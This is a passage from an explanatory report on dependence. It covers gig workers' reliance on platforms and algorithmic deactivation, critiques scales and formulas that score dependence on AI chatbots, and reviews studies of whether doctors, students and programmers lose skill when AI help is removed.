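The favourable result applies to people who get hired. Only 8% of the 192,627 applicants found any work on the platform in those 30 months. Stanton and Thomas estimate that hired workers gained $4.52 million in total, or about $2.05 million after subtracting the value of the time all applicants spent applying. The estimates leave out the platform's profit, and the data predate its use of algorithms to recommend workers. A survey of 113 workers in 2023 found similar mark-ups, though it included only people who had been hired at least once.

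A large surplus benefits a worker while she has the job, but it also means she loses more if the job ends. The typical job on the platform took 16 hours a week. A worker who lost it would be about $32 a week worse off if she could move straight to her next-best use of that time. Until she found other paid work, she would lose about $145 a week in cash. In Emerson's terms, a better-paying platform can make its workers more dependent on it, even though it treats them well.

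### Where software manages the work

On ride-hailing, delivery and care platforms, software makes many of the decisions a manager would otherwise make. At four points, it can affect a worker's ability to leave the platform.

| Decision | What the software does | Effect on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Offers jobs and approves people for shifts | Turning down offers while busy on another app can mean worse offers later |
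| Pay | Calculates pay for each job, often by undisclosed rules | A worker cannot easily compare next week's pay with a rival's |
| Rating | Tracks customer scores, punctuality and accepted jobs | Her record stays behind if she moves |
| Dismissal | Suspends or closes accounts ("deactivation") | She has to leave whether or not she has an alternative |

Some of this is simpler automation, since averaging customer scores takes only arithmetic. Companies disclose too little about their pay and dismissal systems for outsiders to tell which use AI and which follow fixed rules.

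Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven companies in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Instacart, and says that all but Amazon Flex use opaque, changing algorithms to calculate pay. Its evidence includes interviews with 95 workers in several states and a survey of 127 workers in Texas. Median pay in the survey was $5.12 an hour, nearly 30% below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. That figure deducts work expenses and the value of benefits that an employer would normally provide, so it is lower than the cash a worker takes home. The survey did not use a random sample, and Human Rights Watch warns that the results don't generalise to other workers.

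One Houston driver said his pay ranged from $2 to $20 an hour, which makes it hard to know whether leaving would be worthwhile. Many of the workers also had little money to fall back on while they looked for other work. In the same survey, 44 people said they could not cover a $400 emergency, and another 64 said they would have to borrow.

Research on pay and research on working conditions point to different remedies. Human Rights Watch wants gig workers to have employees' rights, including the minimum wage. Stanton and Thomas simulated a 10% tax on hiring, similar to employers' payroll taxes, and found that workers would lose overall because employers would post fewer jobs. Fisher and Allon and colleagues likewise conclude that minimum pay rules for drivers can backfire. These predictions come from models, but they suggest that a higher rate per job does not necessarily give workers a better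 range of options.

### Dismissal without a manager

Elasticity measures what happens when workers choose to leave, but a platform can also end the relationship itself by deactivating a worker, who then finds out at once how good her alternatives are. Of the 127 workers in the Texas survey, 40 said that a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said it had later cleared them. Most said they had received no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all had struggled to understand how to appeal. Appeals usually went through the app or to call-centre staff with little power to reverse the decision.

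Human Rights Watch takes the number of people cleared as a sign of a high error rate. It may be, but about 20 people are too few for a reliable rate, and the sample may be skewed. Workers whose accounts stayed closed may have moved on and be harder to survey, which would make the share cleared look too high. That share also leaves out any mistakes the companies never corrected. As with India's rations, a better estimate would start from a full list, such as every account active on a certain day. Researchers could trace the account holders a year later to see who had lost access and how much of their income they had replaced.

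Other research supports the complaint about appeals. Fairwork (2025), a project coordinated from Oxford and Berlin that rates working conditions on platforms, assessed 11 companies in the United States. It reviewed their published policies, invited them to submit evidence and interviewed 79 workers in 27 states and the District of Columbia. None of the 11 earned the point for fair management, which requires a proper way to appeal against decisions. Fairwork found sufficient evidence of pay at or above the minimum wage after costs at only one company, ShiftMed, a nursing company that treats its workers as employees.

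Fairwork describes its interviews as case studies that are not statistically representative, so they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Fairwork withholds a point when it does not find enough evidence of good practice, so a company that shares nothing will score badly even if it treats people well.

Some of the companies had replaced phone numbers and email addresses with a chatbot, which workers used to dispute their pay, cancel shifts and ask for help in an emergency. Some workers worried that losing access to the app would leave them with no way to contact the company. A nurse or carer on Clipboard Health, another staffing platform, complained that there was "nobody that you can get a hold of immediately".

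In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. It covers the self-employed as well as employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026). Under the treaty, workers should be able to get an explanation and a human review of significant automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026). The treaty binds only countries that ratify it.

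## Scores for dependence on AI

Labour economists infer how dependent workers are on an employer from how few leave when pay falls. Chatbot researchers have tried to score dependence directly by questioning users, comparing what people and machines achieve, or simulating how skills might decline.

### Questionnaires

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, nearly all of them surveys. The researchers who ran these studies used words such as "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably for compulsive use, emotional attachment and handing over one's thinking to AI. Many had adapted a questionnaire about another habit, such as using social media or smartphones or, in one case, eating fast food.

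Scores can be hard to compare even when the questionnaires have the same origin. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* used five statements adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, with answers from 1 to 4. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI Dependence on Work Engagement* used eight such statements, with answers from 1 to 5. Both questionnaires included the statement "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence".

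Newer scales cover more aspects of dependence. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews and theories of problematic internet use for its 20 statements about loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, mood and negative effects. The 22-item scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* also covers reliance on AI for thinking, with statements such as "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first".

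Researchers can also interpret the same scale differently. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes an eight-item scale as covering compulsively consulting a chatbot and having difficulty functioning without one. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* treats scores on that scale as a measure of how much people rely on chatbots, not as evidence of addiction. The scale has no clinical cut-off score to mark where use becomes a problem.

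The Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) separates practical reliance from emotional reliance. Users rate six statements about tasks and decisions and six about companionship, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested a Spanish translation on 386 people in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one (*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*). Even in this group, the average answer to every statement was on the "disagree" side. The table gives five of the statements in shortened form.

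| Statement | Average answer (1–6) | What else agreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| I feel less confident deciding without it | 2.5 | A second opinion helps |
| I use it for decisions I could make myself with some effort | 3.0 | It saves effort, and the skill is intact |
| I feel more pleased completing tasks with it | 3.1 | The work is better or faster |
| I tell it about my private life | 2.9 | The question was about a private matter |
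| It makes me feel less alone when I need to talk | 1.9 | It adds to the company of friends |

A user who agrees with the second statement is saying that she can decide for herself, but her agreement raises her dependency score. In Sen's terms, the item measures a functioning (what she does) but does not measure the capability (what she is able to do).

Tran and colleagues validated the scale by checking patterns in the answers. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with others in the same half of the scale. A model with two kinds of dependency fitted much better than a model with one, although two of the usual measures of fit missed their recommended limits. Higher scorers also trusted their chatbot more and scored higher on a test for internet addiction. These results don't show that high scorers would manage worse without a chatbot, because the researchers didn't test anyone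 without one.

### Useful reliance or illness

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to measuring dependence on AI with criteria from addiction research. They count at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. Needing more and more alcohol and feeling bad without it may well be signs of illness, but a programmer who uses a chatbot for more of her work each month and is annoyed when it goes down may just have found a good tool. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm, distress, impaired control and trouble functioning, which existing studies don't provide.

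Dagnino and colleagues partly agree, writing that most scales presuppose that problematic AI use works like gambling or gaming instead of testing whether it does. But they also found consistent links between compulsive use and depression, loneliness and social anxiety, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every high scorer as merely a keen user. Most of the studies questioned people only once, and loneliness may lead to chatbot use as easily as chatbot use leads to loneliness.

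Some researchers avoid the medical label. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) presents the LLM-D12 as a measure of strong functional and emotional reliance rather than a diagnosis. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) sorts students by whether they keep control of the ideas in their writing and how critically they check a chatbot's output. Two students who use a chatbot every day can therefore fall into different groups, even though they would score the same on a simple count of use.

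### How young adults describe it

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 what dependence meant to them and whether they felt it. Seventy-four said they felt dependent. But these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to detect dependence. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4.

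Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match users' experience. The problem may mostly be where the scales set the threshold for dependence, since the 74 still scored higher than the other participants on most of the relevant statements. The scales may therefore rank people reasonably well without showing who is dependent. People can also depend on something without relying on it *too much*, as many do with a car.

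Participants associated dependence with using chatbots constantly and for everything, saving time, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional problems. One programmer now mostly reviewed code instead of writing it, and felt their coding skills starting to fade. Another participant sometimes felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn things without one. The study recorded these feelings of lost ability but did not test anyone's skills.

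Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Sessions were about as long in both groups. Some American states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, so someone who asks 20 short questions a day would not be warned.

Asking people whether they are dependent may lead them to overstate their dependence. In an experiment with 824 adults, many called their Instagram use an addiction after researchers suggested the idea, even without real symptoms, according to To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media*. Milton and colleagues may have had a similar effect on participants by asking them to define AI dependence and then say whether the definition applied to them.

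### The Dependency Ratio

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, calculate dependence from performance instead. If $Q_A$ is the AI's score on a task when it works alone, and $Q_{HA}$ is the score of a person working with it, the Dependency Ratio and the Human Reliance Index are

$$D = \frac{Q_A}{Q_{HA}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad HRI = 1 - D = \frac{Q_{HA} - Q_A}{Q_{HA}}$$

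A high Human Reliance Index ($HRI$) is supposed to mean, despite the name, that the person contributes a lot. In the paper's example, an operator looks for the cause of a machine fault. The AI alone is right 80% of the time, and the operator and AI together are right 92% of the time. $D$ is therefore 0.87 and the $HRI$ is 0.13, which Di Santi and Florida classify as AI-dominated.

Neither formula includes $Q_H$, the person's score without AI. The table compares two invented operators. Hana has the scores from the paper's example, while Ivan scores much lower without AI.

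| | Hana | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Alone ($Q_H$) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| AI alone ($Q_A$) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With AI ($Q_{HA}$) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dependency Ratio | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Human Reliance Index | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Performance lost without AI | 24% | 67% |

Hana and Ivan are equally dependent according to the ratio, but if the AI fails, Hana still diagnoses seven faults in ten and Ivan only three. The last row shows this difference as $(Q_{HA} - Q_H)/Q_{HA}$, which is not one of the paper's metrics.

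Di Santi and Florida also propose a Cognitive Amplification Index, which compares the team with whichever partner does better alone:

$$CAI^* = \frac{Q_{HA} - \max(Q_H, Q_A)}{\max(Q_H, Q_A)}$$

This is 0.15 for both operators. Whenever the AI is the stronger partner, the index equals $1/D - 1$, so it gives no information beyond the ratio.

The ratio can also change when a person's dependence does not. Suppose an update raises the AI's own score to 0.90 and the team still scores 0.92. $D$ rises to 0.98, although Hana can do as much alone as before. In one of Di Santi and Florida's simulations, $D$ was 1.00 for agents that delegated everything. It was 1.48 for the agents that used AI least, because they performed poorly. Di Santi and Florida interpret values above 1 as a sign of ineffective teamwork, but that makes the ratio a poor measure of dependence.

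Their fourth metric, the Human Cognitive Drift Rate, does include unaided performance. It is the change in $Q_H$ between two tests without AI, divided by the time between them. If Hana's score falls from 0.70 to 0.64 in a year, her drift rate is −0.005 a month, but her Dependency Ratio could stay at 0.87. Di Santi and Florida recommend reading all four metrics together, and have so far tried them only on simulated agents.

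*Beyond Feeling Better* uses the share of occasions on which someone turns to a chatbot as its proxy for dependence, so it needs no performance scores. This share captures habit, which the Dependency Ratio misses, but it can stay the same when someone loses human support. Suppose a woman has 40 upsetting moments a month. She takes 10 to a chatbot and 20 to friends, and handles 10 alone, so her share is 0.25. If her friends move away and she handles 30 alone, her share is still 0.25.

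### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when reliance on AI will destroy human skill. Their model tracks human capability $H$, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, written here as $x$:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-x) - \beta H x$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[\gamma(K-H) + \delta x]$$

In the first equation, people learn at rate $\alpha$ from the tasks they still do, and forget at rate $\beta$ as they delegate. Learning also depends on existing skill, though a small term ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) lets people start again from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own (with strength $\gamma$) and when others delegate (with strength $\delta$).

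In this model, delegation lowers skill, which widens the gap between person and AI and encourages more delegation. For $K$ below 1, the equations have only two stable outcomes: full capability with no delegation, or no capability with complete delegation. The model therefore rules out a person who delegates half her work and stays competent for decades, even if evidence shows that such people exist.

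Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of $K$. Average capability ended above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

### Where the threshold comes from

The tipping point of the equations themselves is $K = 1$. The lower figure of 0.85 comes from noisy simulations in which people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With the paper's values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$, both 0.5, delegation grows whenever $K - H + x$ is above zero. For an AI with $K = 0.85$, two different starting points give

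$$0.85 - 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85 - 0.95 + 0.02 = -0.08$$

The first group delegates more and more. The second, which starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks, stops delegating and returns to full capability. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how skilled people are at the start. Park and colleagues found that it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied learning, forgetting and social pressure, but they did not vary the starting point in that test. The simulations also use a setting for the range of tasks AI can do, which appears in neither equation.

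The calibration data provide little support for the threshold. Park and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate to one observed decline in each of four fields, including a 21% fall in doctors' detection rates after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies. With one observation and one adjustable rate, a perfect fit is guaranteed, as they acknowledge. Some of the declines are also doubtful:

- For navigation, they infer a 30% loss from the correlation of −0.68 among Dahmani and Bohbot's 13 returning drivers. A correlation shows that heavier GPS users declined more, not how much the average driver lost.
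- For aviation, they treat the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% fall in average capability.

The simulations behind the 0.85 figure use a $\beta$ of 0.03 per step rather than any of the four fitted rates. The length of a step is unspecified.

Park and colleagues' largest test of their model uses 102 national results from the PISA school mathematics tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these results closely ($R^2 = 0.946$), but the test uses only the first equation, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. It cannot test the feedback that creates the threshold, and the last results predate ChatGPT.

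To place real systems on the scale, Park and colleagues take an AI's scores on four tests, covering knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and divide them by expert scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025, so by this measure the world passed the threshold years ago. But the model subtracts human capability from $K$, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. In the PISA data, the average pupil in 2003 has a capability of 0.64, but this is measured against a theoretical maximum in mathematics and is not comparable with an AI's score relative to expert lawyers. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

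### Whether lost skill can return

Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Setting delegation to zero in the first equation gives the time to get from no capability to half:

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} = \frac{\ln 102}{0.0505} \approx 92$$

| Source of the estimate | Steps from zero to half capability |
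|---|---|
| The paper's supplement | About 2,000 |
| The paper's sensitivity analysis | 77.8 |
| Solving the first equation | 92 |
| The same, if learning needed no existing skill | 14 |

The figure of 2,000 equals $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which uses the pace of learning when capability is lowest and ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Under the same equation, complete delegation reduces capability from 0.99 to 0.01 in about 153 steps, and practice without AI restores it in about 168, so recovery is slow but only slightly slower than the loss. The last row of the table shows how much the recovery time depends on the assumption that learning requires existing skill. People can learn subjects from scratch, and the model represents teachers and textbooks only through $\varepsilon$.

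The equations support the narrower claim that dependence can persist indefinitely, even though it could be reversed. People who have lost their skills keep delegating as long as a highly capable AI remains available, because the AI does the work better than they can. If no one is left to teach a skill, recovery would be harder than the equations suggest.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of their tasks without AI. The table gives average capability at the end of the simulations with $K = 0.9$.

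| Tasks people must do unaided | Final capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule leaves people with 92% more capability than no rule does, but they still lose over 60% of their starting level of about 0.8. The paper's own figures therefore contradict its statement that the rule preserves most human capability. Only the 40% rule leaves people's capability above 0.5, which Park and colleagues use as their threshold for resilience.

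Some people might also use the time AI saves to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model. Total capability rose slightly while AI could do only one of the skills, but collapsed once it could do both. The model again produces this result because it assumes that delegated skills decay towards zero. To find out how much practice people need to keep a real skill, researchers would have to randomly assign them different amounts of practice and then test them without AI.

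### Dependence of whole countries

The Digital Dependence Index, developed by Maximilian Mayer and Yen-Chi Lu, compares how much countries rely on foreign suppliers for digital goods, infrastructure and intellectual property. This is close to Emerson's idea of dependence, but applied to governments and national economies instead of individuals.

A simplified version of such an index would be the share of a country's digital services that foreign companies supply. Suppose that share is 80%, including the only ride app in a small town with no bus, so the country scores 0.8. A domestic company then buys that app and several others, and the score falls to 0.5. The country is now less exposed to foreign pressure, but the town's residents still have no alternative to the app. Similarly, Waymo is an American company, so a blind passenger's reliance on it in San Francisco adds nothing to America's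 dependence on other countries.

A resident of a highly dependent country may also have plenty of choice on an ordinary day, with five foreign map apps and a paper map. A national index can reveal a risk that all five apps share. If sanctions or a trade dispute cut off foreign suppliers, the apps could all stop working at once, and a survey that counted them as separate exit options would have overstated her choices. The survey could account for this by recording which company and country each alternative depends on.

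## Skill after AI help is removed: doctors, students and programmers

Researchers have recently run removal tests, which measure people's skill once AI help has gone, on doctors, students, programmers and people solving puzzles.

Testing someone once is not enough to show that AI has reduced their skill. Hana, the invented operator from the previous section, scores 22 percentage points lower without AI, but she may never have been able to do better alone. A researcher also needs to know how well she did before she used AI, or how well she would do now if she had kept working alone.

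### How to design a removal test

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a design for AI tools that help people check facts. It would work for many other skills:

1. Test everyone without AI.
2. Randomly assign people to practise with AI, practise without it, or do something unrelated.
3. Straight after the practice, let a random part of the AI group keep the tool for a test while the rest go without.
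4. Test everyone without AI on new problems a week or two later, and again after some months if the skill matters at work.

The third step measures how much the tool helps at that moment, which Trattner calls the tool-removal cost. The last step measures what practising with AI did to later unaided performance:

$$\text{lasting effect} = \text{later score after AI practice} - \text{later score after the alternative}$$

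In Trattner's example, people later tested without AI score 70% if they practised with it, 70% if they practised alone and 60% if they did not practise. Using AI adds 20 points. The people who practised with AI get a lot of help from it, but they learned as much as those who practised alone.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes that managers introduce a tool to teams in random order, so that teams still waiting for it serve as the comparison group. It also recommends measuring how long people take to recover a skill.

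A low score without AI can have several causes. A person may have lost a skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling and defines it as the atrophy of an ability the person previously had. She may instead never have learned the skill, like the novice described in The Next Web's *Never-skilling* who "never gets good in the first place". Or she may be able to do the task but give up sooner. A test before people start using AI separates losing a skill from never learning it, and a record of skipped questions helps identify people who gave up.

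### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The main comparison covers 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

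| | Without AI, before it arrived | Without AI, after it arrived | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall that large would be bad for patients, since doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

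But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Switching the AI on and off by date did not solve the problem, because all the doctors had used it and there was no comparison group of similar doctors who had carried on without it.

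The 25.3% rate with AI is also odd because it is lower than the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved alone. The difference could be chance. If it isn't, either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would also explain part of the fall in the rate without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) doubts that the doctors lost skill, because other measures did not fall significantly. But those measures are also consistent with a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but these were too rare for the data to rule out a large fall.

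Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may simply have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to giving up sooner than to forgetting how to recognize an adenoma.

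### Follow-up studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of skill over three years at one Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The study also lacked a group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

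Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested from the same data that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it. High-grade adenomas, which are closer to cancer than other adenomas, were also more common without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, a size at which AI should make little difference. They thought unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

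If the counts in this exchange are right, the percentages cannot be shares of patients, since 31 of 2,356 patients is 1.3%. They may be shares of all growths found, in which case AI would lower them just by finding more small growths. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common (79 without AI and 72 with it), but cancers were still about twice as common without AI. The dispute therefore does not settle whether the detection rate measures the skill patients most need.

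The study that comes closest to testing doctors' skill after AI help is removed is from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

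| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is still possible. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

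Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI completely. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

A much larger trial shows that a health system can assign AI to hospitals at random. The US Veterans Health Administration gave a colonoscopy AI tool to 42 hospitals and compared them with 97 others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the others. Temporarily turning the AI off in the 42 hospitals would have shown whether their doctors had lost skill compared with doctors in the other 97. The agency has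 since decided to buy the system for all its hospitals, so it will soon have no comparison group.

### Reading and fractions

Experiments on ordinary adults can assign AI at random, which the colonoscopy studies could not do with doctors. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, run online in the United States. In the reading experiment, people answered one comprehension question alone. Half then answered five more with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and the rest answered them without it. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three final questions. The other two experiments used fractions and included more practice problems.

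Each pair in the table lists the AI group first and the control group second. The last column is the share solved divided by the share not skipped.

| Experiment | People | Solved | Skipped | Solved when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

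In the reading experiment, the AI group would have solved about 82% of the questions if it had skipped as few as the control group and been equally accurate on the extra ones. Skipping more questions therefore accounts for roughly half of the 13-percentage-point gap. This split is rough because people may skip questions they would have got wrong.

The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first, which excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems. Weak participants could meet that requirement with AI's help but not alone. When Liu and colleagues instead screened people with a test before the practice, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

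These results do not show that people lost an ability they once had. The AI group missed some practice, then lost the assistant without warning and took the test within minutes. Participants could also skip questions without losing pay, which did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

Paying people for good work may affect how well they do once AI is removed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) paid 1,174 adults in Argentina partly according to how well they solved a business problem and answered follow-up questions. A randomly chosen group could use AI for the problem, but nobody could use it for the follow-up. People who had used AI did no worse on the follow-up than those who had worked alone, and among people with less education,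 AI users did slightly better. But the follow-up questions were about the problem people had just solved, so they tested understanding of that problem more than the ability to solve a new one.

### Puzzles and programming

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured skill before, during and after access to AI. Its 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could spend a small, randomly varied number of points to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged.

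All three groups improved between the first and last phases. People without AI gained 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.32 for people with cheap help, though the difference between cheap help and none could easily be due to chance. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. People with cheap help seem to have learned more slowly rather than lost skill.

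Programmers learning something new showed a larger effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them, and gave a random half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where both researchers work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the engineers were new to Trio, the lower quiz scores show that they learned less, not that they lost existing skills.

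The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Engineers without AI ran into three times as many errors during the task, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, and probably learned from fixing them.

Competitive programming contests can test skill without AI outside the laboratory. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of an online practice site that doesn't prevent AI use, and checked which of them reached international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Programmers who produce the same work with AI can have very different skills, and the contests appear to select those who used AI alongside practice rather than instead of it.

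| Test | AI assigned to people at random? | When they worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland and Japan | No | While still using AI for other patients |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | No | After AI had gone |
| Reading and fractions | Yes | Within minutes |
| Logic puzzles | Yes | In the same session |
| New code library | Yes | In the same session |

None of these studies combines random assignment with a test months later. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui that comes closer. It found lasting deficits in undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework. Trattner describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which linked AI use to higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. The study did not assign AI use at random, so its conclusion depends on assumptions about when and why students started using AI.

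### When guidance avoids the harm

The form of assistance seems to matter a great deal. Trattner summarises a randomised experiment with high-school mathematics students in which unrestricted access to AI improved practice results but lowered later unaided scores. A version that guided students through the problem largely avoided this harm. Because the researchers assigned the versions, this is better evidence than comparing people who chose to use the same tool differently.

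Those comparisons do show similar results. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the best scorers had AI write code and then checked that they understood it, and they averaged 86% on the quiz. Wu and colleagues found that the time people spent thinking before asking for help predicted their progress, but the number of requests did not.

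More diligent people may prefer hints. In the same fractions experiment, people who had AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They can't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so they were probably different to begin with.

### Whether a lost skill is lost autonomy

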